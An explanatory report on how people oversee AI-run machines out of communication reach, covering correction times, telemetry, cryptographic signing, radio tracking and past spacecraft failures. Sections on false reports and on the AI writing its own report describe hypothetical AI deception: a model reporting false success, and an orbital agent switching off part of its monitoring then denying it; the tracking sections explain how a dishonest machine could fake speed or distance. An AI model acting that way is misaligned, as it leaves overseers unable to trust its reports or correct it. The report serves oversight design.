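# Human Oversight of AI Systems Beyond Communication Reach

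## How an AI-run machine gets out of reach

People overseeing an AI system can normally watch it work, interrupt it and, as a last resort, walk over and unplug it. Supervisors of a rover on another planet, a research vehicle under sea ice or a rack of computers in orbit lose some or all of these options. Engineers give such machines software that makes decisions on its own, largely because people couldn't make them in time. A machine is out of reach when nobody can physically inspect it and no message can correct it before the outcome is settled. Reach therefore depends on the decision as well as the machine, so a Mars rover is out of reach while its wheels are slipping but well within reach while its team chooses next month's destination.

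In late November 2024 Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed on Mars in 2021, was nearing the top of its climb out of Jezero Crater. The rover measures its movement by visual odometry, in which software tracks how features on the ground shift between photographs to calculate how far the rover has travelled and how much it has slipped. On 25 November it drove onto ground that had so few distinct features that the software kept losing track, and the drive ended in a fault. Three days later another drive ended in a fault, after visual odometry had failed 21 times in 50 metres. The engineers describe these events in *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026).

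The team learned that each drive had gone wrong only after it was over, when all they could do was change the instructions for the next one. For 3 December they switched off the standard protection against odometry failures and substituted a looser rule that required the software to succeed only once every 20 metres. They accepted this because the ground had proved firm and, by its design specifications, the rover can still free itself after 20 metres of wheel motion without any progress. The odometry kept failing for the first 26 metres, then recovered as the terrain became more varied. No one steered the rover during the drive, so the engineers had to decide beforehand how much blind driving they would accept.

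A company blog post, Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, describes this condition as "always operating in the past". The drives in that post, on 8 and 10 December 2025, also help define "AI-run". Anthropic's model Claude chose the route on Earth, where people could still reject it. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover, ran the commands through a virtual replica of the vehicle and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything. The software aboard the rover steers around rocks between instructions, and nobody can reject its choices before the rover acts on them. According to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026), the rover had driven itself for over 90 percent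 of the 45.22 kilometres it had covered by 11 October 2026.

### Distance, blocked links and no way to visit

Distance is the obvious cause, because radio signals travel at the speed of light. The one-way delay between a supervisor on Earth and a machine is 1.3 seconds for the Moon and 3 to 22 minutes for Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits (NASA, *What Is a Light-Day?*). The extreme case is Voyager 1, a probe that NASA launched in 1977. On 18 November 2026 it became the first spacecraft to reach a full light-day from Earth, about 25.9 billion kilometres. NASA could not confirm the crossing until the next day, when the probe's signal arrived (Boucher, 2026, *Voyager 1 reaches one light-day from Earth*).

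An obstacle can also break a link, even over a short distance. Seawater absorbs most radio within metres. Sound travels further through water, but it is slow and carries little data, and a vehicle beneath an ice sheet cannot surface to use a satellite. An orbiter loses contact whenever it passes behind its planet. Roughly every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and NASA stops sending commands there for about two weeks because the hot gas around the Sun can garble them, and a garbled command may be worse than none. Any period without contact, planned or not, is a blackout.

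The remaining cause, lack of physical access, is easier to miss because the communication link may be excellent. A signal takes less than two milliseconds to reach a satellite 550 kilometres directly overhead. With enough ground stations or relay satellites, engineers could read the logs of a computer there about as easily as those of one in another city. But they cannot open the case, swap a board, attach their own instruments or cut the power by hand. Every check and correction has to go through the link, and often through the same computers the engineers have begun to doubt. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025) lists "accessible maintenance" and frequent human oversight among the assumptions that most AI research carries over from Earth. The first fails for a computer in orbit, and the second becomes weaker, though less obviously. An AI model can complete many actions while a person is still reading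 the first alert, and that person cannot send a technician to the machine as they could on the ground.

Three machines serve as examples in the rest of this report, one for each cause. Perseverance's onboard planner is software that reschedules the rover's activities without waiting for instructions from Earth, and has been in regular use since October 2023. The under-ice research vehicle is an uncrewed submersible that surveys the water beneath sea ice or an ice shelf and loses contact with its ship for a day at a time. The orbital data centre is one or more satellites carrying computers that run AI models.

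The causes can mix. NASA was planning to put a station called Gateway in orbit around the Moon, where a radio signal from Earth would have reached it in just over a second. Yet Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports a requirement that Gateway run for up to 21 days without any ground communication when no crew was aboard. That is about 700,000 times as long as a signal takes to go to the Moon and back, so signal delay can hardly have been the reason.

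### How long a correction takes

An AI-run machine sends its supervisors telemetry, which is data about its state and actions, such as temperatures, battery charge, position, and which activities finished or failed. The supervisors send commands, which are instructions for the machine. Both can be sent only during a contact window, a period when the machine and its supervisors can exchange signals.

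A spacecraft can stay in contact without sending telemetry, as Voyager 1 did in the week of its milestone. On 14 November its team noticed that it had stopped sending science and engineering data, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). The probe was still transmitting a strong carrier, the plain radio wave onto which a spacecraft normally encodes its data. Engineers can tell from a carrier alone that the transmitter works and that the antenna still points at Earth, but little else.

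Correction time is the time from an event aboard to the arrival of a human command that responds to it. It has five parts:

*correction time = wait for a downlink + one-way delay + human analysis + wait for an uplink + one-way delay*

The downlink is the machine's transmission to its supervisors, and the uplink is their transmission to the machine. For a Mars rover, "human analysis" means assessing the vehicle, choosing new activities, turning them into commands, and verifying and reviewing those commands. An override is a human command that replaces or stops what the machine is doing. It can help only if the hazard takes longer to develop than the correction time.

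Suppose that contact with a machine on the Moon is continuous and that a flight controller needs five minutes to understand an alarm and answer it. The correction time is then 300 seconds plus twice the one-way signal delay of 1.3 seconds, or just over five minutes, and signal delay makes up less than one percent of it. If an operator with a finger on the stop button reacts in two seconds, the correction time falls to 4.6 seconds, and signal delay makes up more than half of it. A rover moving at ten centimetres a second would roll another 46 centimetres in that time, which an operator can allow for by keeping it half a metre from any edge. During five minutes of analysis, it would roll 30 metres.

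Mars is quite different, mostly because of the timetable. Gaines, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, describe the routine for Curiosity, the older of the two rovers now working there. It moves mostly by day. Later in the day, one or two orbiters pass over and relay its data to Earth. The team plans through the Martian night and sends new commands the next Martian morning. Suppose a drive goes wrong 20 hours before those commands are due, an orbiter passes over four hours later, and the team needs eight hours to produce a new plan. The correction takes 20 hours whether Mars is at its nearest or its farthest. Signals spend between 6 and 44 minutes of that time travelling between Mars and Earth, and a longer delay only uses up time that the finished plan would have spent waiting for morning.

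A sol, or Martian day, is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so a team that works through every Martian night has to start 40 minutes later each day and goes right round the clock in about a month. The Curiosity rover's team did this for its first three months, then stopped because it wore people out. On ordinary Earth hours, the evening data often arrives while the team is asleep, planning runs past the Martian morning, and the commands wait until the next Martian morning. Gaines and colleagues call the sols in between "restricted". On these sols the rover gets only work that will not change its situation much, because after something like a long drive the planners would lack the information they need for the following sol. Weekends and holidays lengthen the gap, with one plan covering several sols.

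The under-ice vehicle is the simplest case to calculate and has the worst result. Suppose something goes wrong two hours into a 24-hour dive. The supervisors find out 22 hours later, when the vehicle surfaces. If they need an hour to respond and the vehicle waits for them at the ice edge, the correction time is 23 hours. But if it surfaces for only half an hour before its next dive, their response is 30 minutes too late and can't reach the vehicle until it surfaces again, 46 and a half hours after the event.

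| Case | Wait for downlink | Signal, both ways | Human analysis | Wait for uplink | Correction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, continuous contact | none | 2.6 s | 5 min | none | about 5 min |
| Mars at its nearest | 4 h | 6 min | 8 h | 7 h 54 min | 20 h |
| Mars at its farthest | 4 h | 44 min | 8 h | 7 h 16 min | 20 h |
| Mars at its farthest, one morning missed | 4 h | 44 min | 8 h | 31 h 56 min | 44 h 40 min |
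| Under ice, vehicle waits afterwards | 22 h | under 1 s | 1 h | none | 23 h |
| Under ice, half an hour at the surface | 22 h | under 1 s | 1 h | 23 h 30 min | 46 h 30 min |

The waits and hours of analysis in the table are illustrative; only the signal delays are fixed by nature. (In the row with a missed morning, some of the extra sol would fall before the team starts work, but the total is the same.) Another mission would have different figures, but its timetable would have to be very different for signal delay to be the largest part of the total at Mars. Perseverance's record is consistent with this. Three sols passed between its first and second failed drives on the bland ground, and five more before the drive that got through, when Mars was less than ten light-minutes away. Some of that time may have gone on other work, so it is only an upper bound on the correction time.

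Discussions of the problem tend to start from the communication delay. Mavrakis, Law and Shum (2025), in *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges*, point to delays of several minutes to nearly an hour, which make real-time contact with mission control infeasible. That is the right place to start for their subject, astronauts who want to talk to someone. Delays that long also prevent anyone from steering a rover by hand. By the figures in Maimone and colleagues, Perseverance averages about 93 metres an hour when it drives itself, so even with a permanent channel and engineers who answered instantly, it would cover between 9 and 68 metres before a command to stop could reach it. But whether anyone can rescue the rover from a slower problem, such as a battery that loses a little more charge every night, depends mainly on the timetable and the planning.

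The timetable matters because people can change it. More relay orbiters would shorten both waits, and a night shift would prevent the missed mornings. Cutting the analysis from eight hours to five would help only on days when the shorter analysis finishes in time for a session that the longer one would miss. If both would be ready before morning, the commands reach Mars no sooner.

Frank describes an experiment in which NASA teams tested the effect of delay by itself. They ran simulated missions in a mock-up habitat, with equipment failures and medical emergencies, at delays of 1.2 to 5 seconds for the Moon, 50 seconds for a near-Earth asteroid and 300 seconds for Mars. The mental workload of crew and flight controllers generally rose with the delay, and planning and fault-finding software reduced it. This is decent evidence that delay makes people's work harder as well as postponing it.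 But 300 seconds is near the short end of the range for Mars, and Frank mentions no trial in which people waited most of a day for a communications pass.

The formula also assumes that one exchange is enough, but often the first telemetry after a fault shows only that more is needed. In *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026), Voyager's project manager, Suzanne Dodd, says, "It takes two days to diagnose anything". Each further question takes another two days. A similar fault on Voyager 1 in November 2023 took until June 2024 to fix, according to *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026). Seven months is long enough for about a hundred round trips, so even at that distance much of the time was probably spent working out what to ask. Tangermann also mentions a 48-hour blackout in October 2026 that ended by itself. Even if engineers had responded the moment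 the signal stopped arriving, their command would have reached the probe just as the problem was ending.

### Honest failure and false reports

Everything so far assumes that the telemetry is true. It was true for Perseverance on the bland ground, where the rover's odometry failed but the record that reached Earth accurately showed the failures. This is an honest failure, in which the machine may be broken or badly designed but its reports can be believed. Most spacecraft operating practices developed around failures of this kind.

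The reports can also be false, because of a fault, an intruder who has taken over some of the software, or the AI's own aims. A mild fault of this kind occurred on the Perseverance rover. The rover carries a commercial processor that is faster than its main computers but lacks their protection against radiation. Engineers use it to work out the rover's position by matching its pictures against a map made from orbit. Maimone and colleagues report that the same input began to give positions that differed by less than a millimetre. The team traced this to at least 46 weak memory cells that could not reliably hold a 1 and dropped to 0 within seconds. Nothing aboard had raised an alarm. The errors were too small to matter, and the team noticed them only because it had run the calculation more than once.

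The remedy has two parts. New software keeps the program away from memory known to be bad, and the rover repeats the calculation, accepting a position only if two runs agree to within about ten centimetres. On 2 February 2026 the first attempt failed a memory check, the next two matched exactly, and the rover accepted the result. Repeating the calculation is a good defence against accidents, since random errors are unlikely to push two runs to the same wrong place. It does very little to stop an intruder, who could alter the program to give the same false position every time, so that the two runs would still agree.

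An AI with aims of its own would raise the same difficulty without any break-in. Suppose training has rewarded a model for finishing tasks, and its supervisors would halt the work if it admitted failure. A false report of success would then serve the model's goal. The onboard planner is a poor candidate for this. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) explains that the planner takes activities in order of priority, puts each into the first slot that satisfies the constraints and never reconsiders. This leaves little room for a hidden purpose. A large language model in an orbital data centre is a more serious candidate, because it can pursue a goal over many steps and also write the account of what it did.

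If a machine reports its failure accurately, supervisors can begin their analysis when the telemetry arrives and work out beforehand how long a correction will take. False reports delay the analysis until somebody has another reason to look. If the under-ice vehicle surfaces after 24 hours with a log that wrongly shows no problems, the correction time is no longer 23 hours. It lasts until someone finds evidence from another source, and there may not be any.

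## Telemetry, the machine's report on itself

Supervisors know a distant machine mostly through its telemetry, which goes through several stages of processing before they see it. Sensors measure temperatures, voltages, motor positions and so on, often many times a second. Software selects some of these readings, shortens or compresses them, and puts them in a queue. Other software divides the queue into packets, and the transmitter sends as many as the contact window allows. Any of these steps can introduce an error or a deliberate falsehood.

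Much of the processing is meant to save space. *Flight Software Case Study* (Carsten, 2024) explains the usual methods to other programmers at JPL. The software on Curiosity and Perseverance mostly stores decimal numbers in 64 bits, but a programmer can send a reading in 32, or round it and send it in 16. The software can also reduce a long series of motor readings to a minimum, a maximum and an average. If this summary looks normal, operators may delete the full series without downloading it. The most detailed data goes into a buffer that the software continually overwrites and saves only when it detects a fault. The software can also send data about a fault ahead of everything else in the queue. It does neither for a fault it doesn't recognise.

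On Perseverance, the software that makes decisions has little control over the software that reports them. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) lists about 90 tasks on the rover's computer, with separate ones for compression, packet-making and the downlink. The onboard planner cannot open, close or move a communication window. A misbehaving planner could waste a day of the rover's time, but it would have no obvious way to keep that out of the telemetry.

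### Five properties of a report

People who ask whether they can trust a report may have any of five properties in mind. A report is authentic if it came from the machine it appears to come from, and unaltered if nobody changed it on the way. It is fresh if the machine made it for the present occasion and it isn't a replay of an old report. It is complete if it leaves out nothing its readers need to judge what happened, and true if it matches what happened.

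Cryptography deals well with forgery, alteration and repetition. A computer aboard signs each report by calculating a short number, the signature, from the report and a secret key, and sends it with the report. The supervisors hold a matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. If someone without the secret key invents a report, or changes one bit of a real one, the check fails. The computer also adds a serial number to each report before signing it, so an old report sent again carries an old number. An attacker could still hold back a new report and deliver it a day late. To prevent that, the machine can include the time, or the supervisors can send it a random number to include in its answer, which requires a round trip. These measures add little data. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long, which even a link of 160 bits per second can carry in 3.2 seconds.

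The signing computer signs whatever it receives, true or false. Signatures would have made no difference to the slightly wrong positions that Perseverance calculated with its weak memory cells. Counters help a little with completeness, because a missing serial number reveals that a report disappeared after the machine numbered it, but they can't reveal an event that the software never recorded.

The classic work on this problem concerned seismometers that one country (the monitor) would bury in a rival's territory (the host) to check compliance with a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests. The monitor worries that the host will replace the record of an explosion with a record of a quiet day. The host worries that the equipment will send out other secrets along with the seismic data, so it refuses to let the monitor encrypt the transmissions. Gustavus Simmons worked on this at Sandia National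 Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and presented a full solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). In his system, everyone can read the data. Each party supplies its own authentication channel, and the channels are linked so that each party has to trust only its own. Nobody can forge a reading undetected unless all the parties conspire. The parties can also convince an outside arbiter that the data is authentic. Otherwise, a host accused of cheating could reply that the monitor had made up the evidence.

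Simmons assumes that a working sensor system exists and that deception requires forging, modifying or resending its data. The solution therefore ensures that reports are authentic, unaltered and fresh, but relies on the assumption for their completeness and truth. Even with a perfect sensor, a host could muffle the shock of its bomb by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and the sensor would send a correctly signed record of a small tremor.

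The assumption is even weaker for a machine run by an AI. The seismometer was a simple instrument that the monitor had reason to trust, and the threat came from the people around it. In an orbital data centre, the threat may be the model itself, which may also be writing the text that the hardware signs.

### What fits through the link

A report can also be incomplete because the link is too slow to carry all of it. Suppose an AI model's log of its reasoning reaches one megabyte, or eight million bits. The time it takes to send depends on the link. Voyager 1 usually transmits at 160 bits per second. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives three rates for that spacecraft, two for transmitting directly to antennas of different sizes on Earth and one for transmitting through an orbiter. The fastest links from a Mars rover to an orbiter run at about two megabits per second.

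| Link | Bits per second | Time to send one megabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 to Earth | 160 | about 14 hours |
| Mars Polar Lander to a 34-metre antenna | 2,100 | 63 minutes |
| Mars Polar Lander to a 70-metre antenna | 12,600 | 11 minutes |
| Mars Polar Lander through an orbiter | 128,000 | 63 seconds |
| Fast link from a rover to an orbiter | 2,000,000 | 4 seconds |

A model that writes 200 characters a second produces 1,600 bits a second and fills a megabyte in 83 minutes. That is ten times what a link at Voyager's rate could carry. Compression might shrink the text to a third or a quarter of its size, but the backlog would still grow every hour. A link of two megabits per second could carry the output of 1,250 such models at once, but the supervisors could not read it all. One megabyte is roughly 170,000 words, which takes a person about eleven hours to read. For an orbital data centre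 with a good link, the supervisors' attention is therefore the limit, and they will read samples or have other software read for them.

The supervisors can also detect later changes to a log that they don't have the bandwidth to download. A cryptographic fingerprint is a 32-byte number calculated from a text, and any change to the text gives a different number. If the model's log runs to 333 pages of 3,000 characters, the machine can send a fingerprint of each page in about nine minutes at 160 bits per second, against 14 hours for the whole log. The supervisors can later ask for any page and use its fingerprint to check that nobody has rewritten it since. But the fingerprint doesn't show whether the page was accurate when the model wrote it.

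Some spacecraft have reported their condition with a single tone. Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched in 1998 to try out new technology, tested onboard software that judged the probe's health and sent one of four tones, ranging from "no need for contact" to "contact urgently needed". New Horizons later spent much of its journey to Pluto in hibernation, sending a weekly tone to show whether all was well. A tone is easy to detect, so the mission needs less time on the large antennas that many spacecraft share and fewer people to monitor the spacecraft.

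A choice among four tones carries two bits of information, too little to convey the cause of a problem, the trend that led to it or the measurements behind the assessment. The tone for good health means only that the software found no readings outside the limits people had set. If a battery faded a little every week, the tone would stay the same until the battery crossed its limit. Two bits also leave no room for a signature or serial number, so if the software froze while transmitting the healthy tone, people on Earth could not tell from the tone that anything was wrong.

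### Two missions with holes in the record

On 20 December 1998 NEAR, a NASA probe on its way to orbit the asteroid Eros, began a 15-minute engine burn. The engine shut down within a fraction of a second. Thirty-seven seconds later the probe's signal disappeared for 27 hours. When contact returned, the probe was stable and facing the Sun, but it had used 29 kilograms of fuel. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) gives the review board's account of what it could reconstruct.

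Engineers worked out the reason for the shutdown within two days. The engine normally jolts the probe sideways as it starts, and the team had set the safety limit for such jolts too low. The probe then made a series of unplanned turns because the script for an aborted burn was missing a command.

Most of what followed is still unexplained. The solar panels turned away from the Sun and the battery ran down. Fifty-nine minutes after the shutdown, the low-voltage protection switched off the data recorder, which needed power to keep its data. The investigators spent about six weeks piecing together a timeline from data left in other onboard computers, mainly partial lists of commands and the highest and lowest values of some readings. They also ran 128 simulations, which matched the probe's behaviour reasonably well for the first 47 minutes. After that, the simulated probe soon recovered unless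 the investigators added another fault, while the real one kept firing its thrusters on and off for hours. The board found 17 software errors but could not fully explain what had happened.

Saving space in telemetry can limit the range of values it can report. One of the surviving readings, the probe's total momentum, was stored in a single byte in tenths of a unit, so it could go no higher than 25.5 units, which corresponds to a spin of about four degrees per second. After the recovery, engineers found the gyroscopes in a mode that they normally enter only above about 11 degrees per second. The probe may therefore have spun nearly three times as fast as its telemetry could show, though the board could not entirely rule out electrical interference as the cause of the mode change.

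Some of the data was false. NEAR turned itself with spinning wheels, and a wrong setting caused its software to report a wheel at top speed as standing still. The calculated momentum briefly looked safe, so the software cancelled the thrusters' 30-minute warm-up and then had to start it again. This delayed the probe's first attempt to shed momentum by seven minutes, and it happened long before anyone on Earth could have checked the reading. Hoffman and colleagues call this kind of error "bad data marked as good" and describe it as deadly for any control system.

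The controllers lost evidence too. They overwrote some of the probe's command memories and failed to download copies of others. Two months later, one of the suspect computers restarted by itself, erasing whatever its memory still held from December.

Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost a year later, sent no such record. On 3 December 1999 it turned to enter the Martian atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth as planned, and nobody heard from it again. The project had decided to spend money only on what directly helped the lander land safely, so it left out descent telemetry, and senior managers agreed. JPL's review board called this "a defensible project decision, but an indefensible programmatic one". Telemetry would have helped the next lander, though it would not have saved this one.

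The board identified a probable cause. When the lander unfolded its legs, sensors in them could briefly give a false signal of touchdown. The software was liable to keep that signal and later switch off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Tests on Earth supported this explanation. But as NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) notes, nobody can know whether the lander got as far as firing its descent engines. The investigators had shown that the design would probably have destroyed the lander if it had survived that long.

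NASA's team concluded that telemetry has to cover critical events, the steps, such as a landing or a major engine burn, that must succeed for the mission to reach its goals. NASA was slow to adopt this practice. CONTOUR, a comet probe, was lost in August 2002 after a rocket burn for which the mission design provided no telemetry coverage, according to NASA's *Contour Mishap Investigation*. By 2005 the practice was more established. *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) reports that JPL requires a spacecraft to transmit data on a critical event live and to store it aboard at the same time, in case power or contact fails temporarily. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center identifies the critical events at a mission's first concept review and checks again in flight that the telemetry for them works. Its *Rules for the Design, Development,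 and Operation of Flight Systems* include a numbered rule on the subject.

A live transmission would probably have settled the question of Mars Polar Lander. It's less clear that the rule would have saved NEAR's record, because NEAR had both a live link and a recorder. It lost the link as it began to turn, and lost the recorder's contents because the turning left the spacecraft short of power. A second copy is useful only if the same accident can't destroy both. A recorder that kept its contents without power would have met that condition. An orbital data centre might meet it by sending a record of each irreversible action to another satellite before carrying out the action.

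### Continuity of knowledge

Nuclear safeguards, like telemetry, begin with a self-report. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that the nonproliferation treaties require states to declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and that inspectors must then verify the declarations. Inspectors can't watch every container in person, so they measure the contents, seal the lid and leave a camera running. As long as the seal is intact and the footage has no gaps, they can assume the last measurement still holds. They call this continuity of knowledge.

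Suppose the camera is off for a month. When it comes back on, it shows the same container in the same place, but not whether the contents are the same. The inspectors have to go back, open the container and measure again. They then know what is there now, but perhaps not where the container has been or what somebody made with any missing material.

Iran is the best-known recent case. In 2022 it removed cameras belonging to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that carries out these inspections. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and would not be able to restore it. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could not get to the enriched uranium there, and that November the agency reported that it had lost continuity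 of knowledge about the uranium too. Satellites can photograph lorries and tunnel entrances at such sites, but they can't measure how much uranium is inside.

Supervisors can't observe a machine out of reach during a communications blackout. An under-ice vehicle is easier to check afterwards because its team can lift it out of the water, open it, and compare its memory with a copy made before the dive. Nobody can do that for an orbital data centre. Suppose one is silent for 48 hours, then resumes transmitting with valid signatures and the right serial numbers. Its supervisors know that the sender has the secret key, but they can't tell from the telemetry whether an intruder replaced the model during the silence and left the key in place. They can ask the machine for evidence of the software it is running now, or repeat its recorded decisions on the ground, but neither check will recover anything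 the machine did during the silence and didn't record.

### When the AI writes the report

Most telemetry starts with a sensor, which can be faulty but has no goals that could affect its readings. An AI agent can also report in words, by summarising its work or answering questions about it. What it writes depends on its training, what is still in its memory and how it was asked, and may also depend on what the agent is trying to achieve.

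Suppose an agent in an orbital data centre takes a routine instruction to free up memory as permission to switch off part of the software that monitors it. Later its supervisors ask whether it touched the monitoring, and it says it did not. It may be hiding what it did, or it may no longer have a record of it. The false denial is equally misleading in both cases to supervisors who have to decide what to do next. Whether the agent's reasoning log would reveal its motive is a separate and harder question.

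The supervisors can recognise the denial as false only if they have other evidence of what the agent did. On the ground such evidence is fairly easy to keep, since the software around an agent can record each of the agent's commands. In orbit, storage and bandwidth are limited, so operators may prefer to download the agent's shorter summary and request the full record only if something looks wrong. Carsten's operators can safely work that way with a motor, because the motor doesn't write the summary. When the agent writes it, a reassuring summary is not a good reason to delete the details. It would be safer to leave the reporting to simple software that the agent cannot change, as with Perseverance's planner. That software would number and sign every command the agent issues, and choose at random which parts of the full log to send.

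## Observation the machine does not control

Even simple reporting software runs aboard the machine it reports on, so a deep enough fault or intrusion can affect it too. Supervisors who doubt the whole machine need independent observation, meaning evidence from an instrument the machine does not control. A reading is independent if the machine, even when faulty or dishonest, could not change it without changing the fact it measures. For example, a spacecraft can change the position reported in its telemetry without moving, but if it moves to change a radar's measurement of its position, that measurement is still correct.

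An observation is independent only if the machine controls no step from the instrument to the person who reads the data. Images from a mountain telescope are not independent if the supervised AI runs the software that processes them. An instrument bolted to the machine can still provide independent observations if the machine cannot interfere with it.

### Speed, distance and direction by radio

Ground stations measure a distant spacecraft's speed along the line of sight, its distance and its direction, according to NASA's summary of *Radiometric Spacecraft Tracking for Deep Space Navigation*.

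For speed, a station transmits a radio wave at a precisely known frequency. A transponder, a radio aboard the spacecraft, multiplies the frequency by a fixed ratio and sends the wave back. If the spacecraft is moving away, each crest of the wave has slightly farther to go than the one before, so the crests return less often than they would from a stationary spacecraft. This change is the Doppler shift. It happens on the way out and again on the way back, so for ordinary spacecraft speeds:

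*frequency shift = 2 × speed × frequency ÷ speed of light*

At 8.4 gigahertz, a common frequency for deep-space links, a speed of one millimetre per second shifts the returning wave's frequency by 0.056 cycles per second. Over a minute, the station would count about three cycles too few out of 504 billion.

To measure distance, the station adds a regular pattern to the wave and times how long the pattern takes to return. It subtracts the transponder's known delay, multiplies the remaining time by the speed of light and halves the result.

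Measuring a spacecraft's direction takes two stations, which NASA's handbook for its Deep Space Network requires to be at different sites. The spacecraft's signal usually reaches one station slightly before the other, and engineers calculate its direction from the time difference and the distance between the stations. The two clocks never agree perfectly, and the atmosphere slows the signal. To cancel these errors, both stations also observe a quasar, a natural radio source in a known direction. If the stations were 8,000 kilometres apart, a remaining error of a tenth of a nanosecond would misplace a spacecraft 200 million kilometres away by about 750 metres.

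Speed is the easiest of these for a dishonest machine to fake, because the transponder is aboard. An AI that could retune it by 56 cycles per second would appear to be moving a metre per second faster or slower. The distance measurements would soon reveal the deception, since an extra metre per second adds up to 86 kilometres in a day, unless the AI also delayed the returning pattern a little more every hour to match. It still could not fake the direction, because the difference between the two arrival times depends on where the transmitter is, not on what it sends.

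### Distance bounding

Because the ranging pattern is regular, a dishonest machine could also predict it and reply early, which would make the machine seem nearer than it is. Cryptographers met the same problem with electronic passes, which can seem to be at the door while answering through a relay from across town. *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994) describes a way to put an upper limit on how far away a device can be.

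The checker sends a single random bit. The machine must reply at once with a bit that depends on the one it received, and the checker times the exchange. They repeat this many times. Afterwards the machine uses its secret key to prove that the replies were its own. A machine that replied before the checker's bit arrived would have to guess, and would be right half the time. Its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

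The machine can seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply. An extra microsecond adds 150 metres, because light covers 300 metres in that time and the checker halves the round trip. But no reply can travel faster than light, so the machine cannot seem nearer than it is unless it has given its key to an accomplice closer to the checker. An honest machine also has to reply quickly for the limit to be useful. If its computer takes a millisecond to process each bit, the limit is 150 kilometres too high, so a small dedicated circuit should send the replies.

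Suppose an intruder has moved an orbital data centre's signing key to a computer on the ground, and the satellite, 550 kilometres overhead, relays each question to that computer. Without the relay, a signal takes 3.7 milliseconds to reach the satellite and return. If the computer is 1,500 kilometres from the satellite, the relay adds at least ten milliseconds, so the supervisors know that something is wrong even though every signature is valid.

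| Observation | The machine's part in it | What a dishonest machine could fake |
|---|---|---|
| Doppler shift | returns the wave at a fixed ratio | its speed, if it can retune the transponder |
| Ordinary ranging | returns a regular pattern | a longer or shorter distance |
| Distance bounding | replies to random bits | a longer distance only |
| Direction from two stations | transmits | nothing about where the transmitter is |
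| Radar echo or photograph | none | its appearance, but hardly its position |

Tracking can establish a machine's path and often its spin. An antenna to one side of the spin axis moves towards the station and away again with each turn, so the received frequency rises and falls. Tracking also reveals unannounced engine burns. A burn along the line of sight shows up at once as a change of speed, while a sideways burn shows up later, as the path departs from the prediction.

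None of these observations show what is happening inside the machine. If an intruder replaced the AI model in an orbital data centre, the orbit would stay the same. An infrared telescope might show roughly how much power the satellite was using, since nearly all of it ends up as heat, but not what the computers were doing with it. Purpose is even harder to observe, because a burn that raises the orbit looks the same whether the AI is avoiding debris or approaching somebody else's satellite.

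### Finding SOHO and Beagle 2

SOHO, a European and American solar observatory about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, lost contact on 25 June 1998. In the hours before, two of its gyroscopes had given conflicting readings of how fast it was rolling. Gyro A read zero because an earlier set of commands had stopped it to save wear, and a missing command had left it stopped. Gyro B correctly showed that the spacecraft was spinning, but the operators quickly decided that B was faulty and switched it off. The control software also relied on A, and kept firing thrusters that made the spin worse. SOHO stopped pointing at the Sun, then lost contact with Earth and power.

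The joint NASA/ESA investigation board (1998) concluded that nothing had gone wrong aboard SOHO and that errors on the ground had caused its loss. The board found that checking whether gyro A was turning, at any time in the five-hour emergency, would have prevented the loss. *SOHO's Recovery* (Vandenbussche, 1999), however, mentions a hardware problem in which three of the four regulators that draw power from the batteries had switched themselves off between January 1997 and May 1998 without anyone noticing. That didn't start the spin, but it left too little battery power for the essential equipment once the solar panels turned away from the Sun.

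For four weeks the recovery team had to rely on calculation. An antenna near Madrid picked up faint signals on the first day, but they turned out not to be from SOHO, so ground instruments can mislead people too. The team's model predicted that the spacecraft would be turning at 4 to 8 degrees per second. On 23 July the 305-metre Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico aimed a 580-kilowatt radio beam at SOHO's expected position, and a 70-metre antenna in California received the echo for more than an hour. This method required only that SOHO reflect the beam, and it confirmed that the spacecraft was there, turning about once a minute, or 6 degrees per second.

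The echo could not show whether the batteries held any charge or the fuel had frozen. It did not explain the accident either, and the board had already outlined the main causes on 10 July, nearly two weeks earlier. The team first detected SOHO's carrier wave on 3 August. On 8 August, after ten hours of repeating a command to charge one battery, they received seven frames of telemetry. They then spent weeks thawing the fuel, and returned the observatory to its normal mode on 25 September.

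Radar from Earth would not work for a probe lost near Mars, because echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance. At 200 million kilometres, SOHO's echo would have been about 300 million times fainter than it was. A camera in orbit around Mars provided the outside observation of Beagle 2.

Beagle 2, a small British-led lander, separated from its mother ship on 19 December 2003 and was due to land on Christmas Day, but nobody ever heard from it. It had no equipment to transmit during the descent, and after landing it could not communicate until all four solar panels had opened and uncovered the antenna. Two inquiries listed possible causes but had no data to rule any of them out, according to *Identification of the Beagle 2 lander on Mars* (Bridges, Clemmet and colleagues, 2017).

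A NASA orbiter that reached Mars in 2006 could photograph the area at 25 to 30 centimetres per pixel, so the lander, 1.7 metres across when fully open, would span about six pixels. The searchers missed it in a dusty picture from 2013. Michael Croon, who had worked on the mother ship's operations team, noticed a gap in the coverage and asked for another picture. In November 2014 he spotted a possible lander in it.

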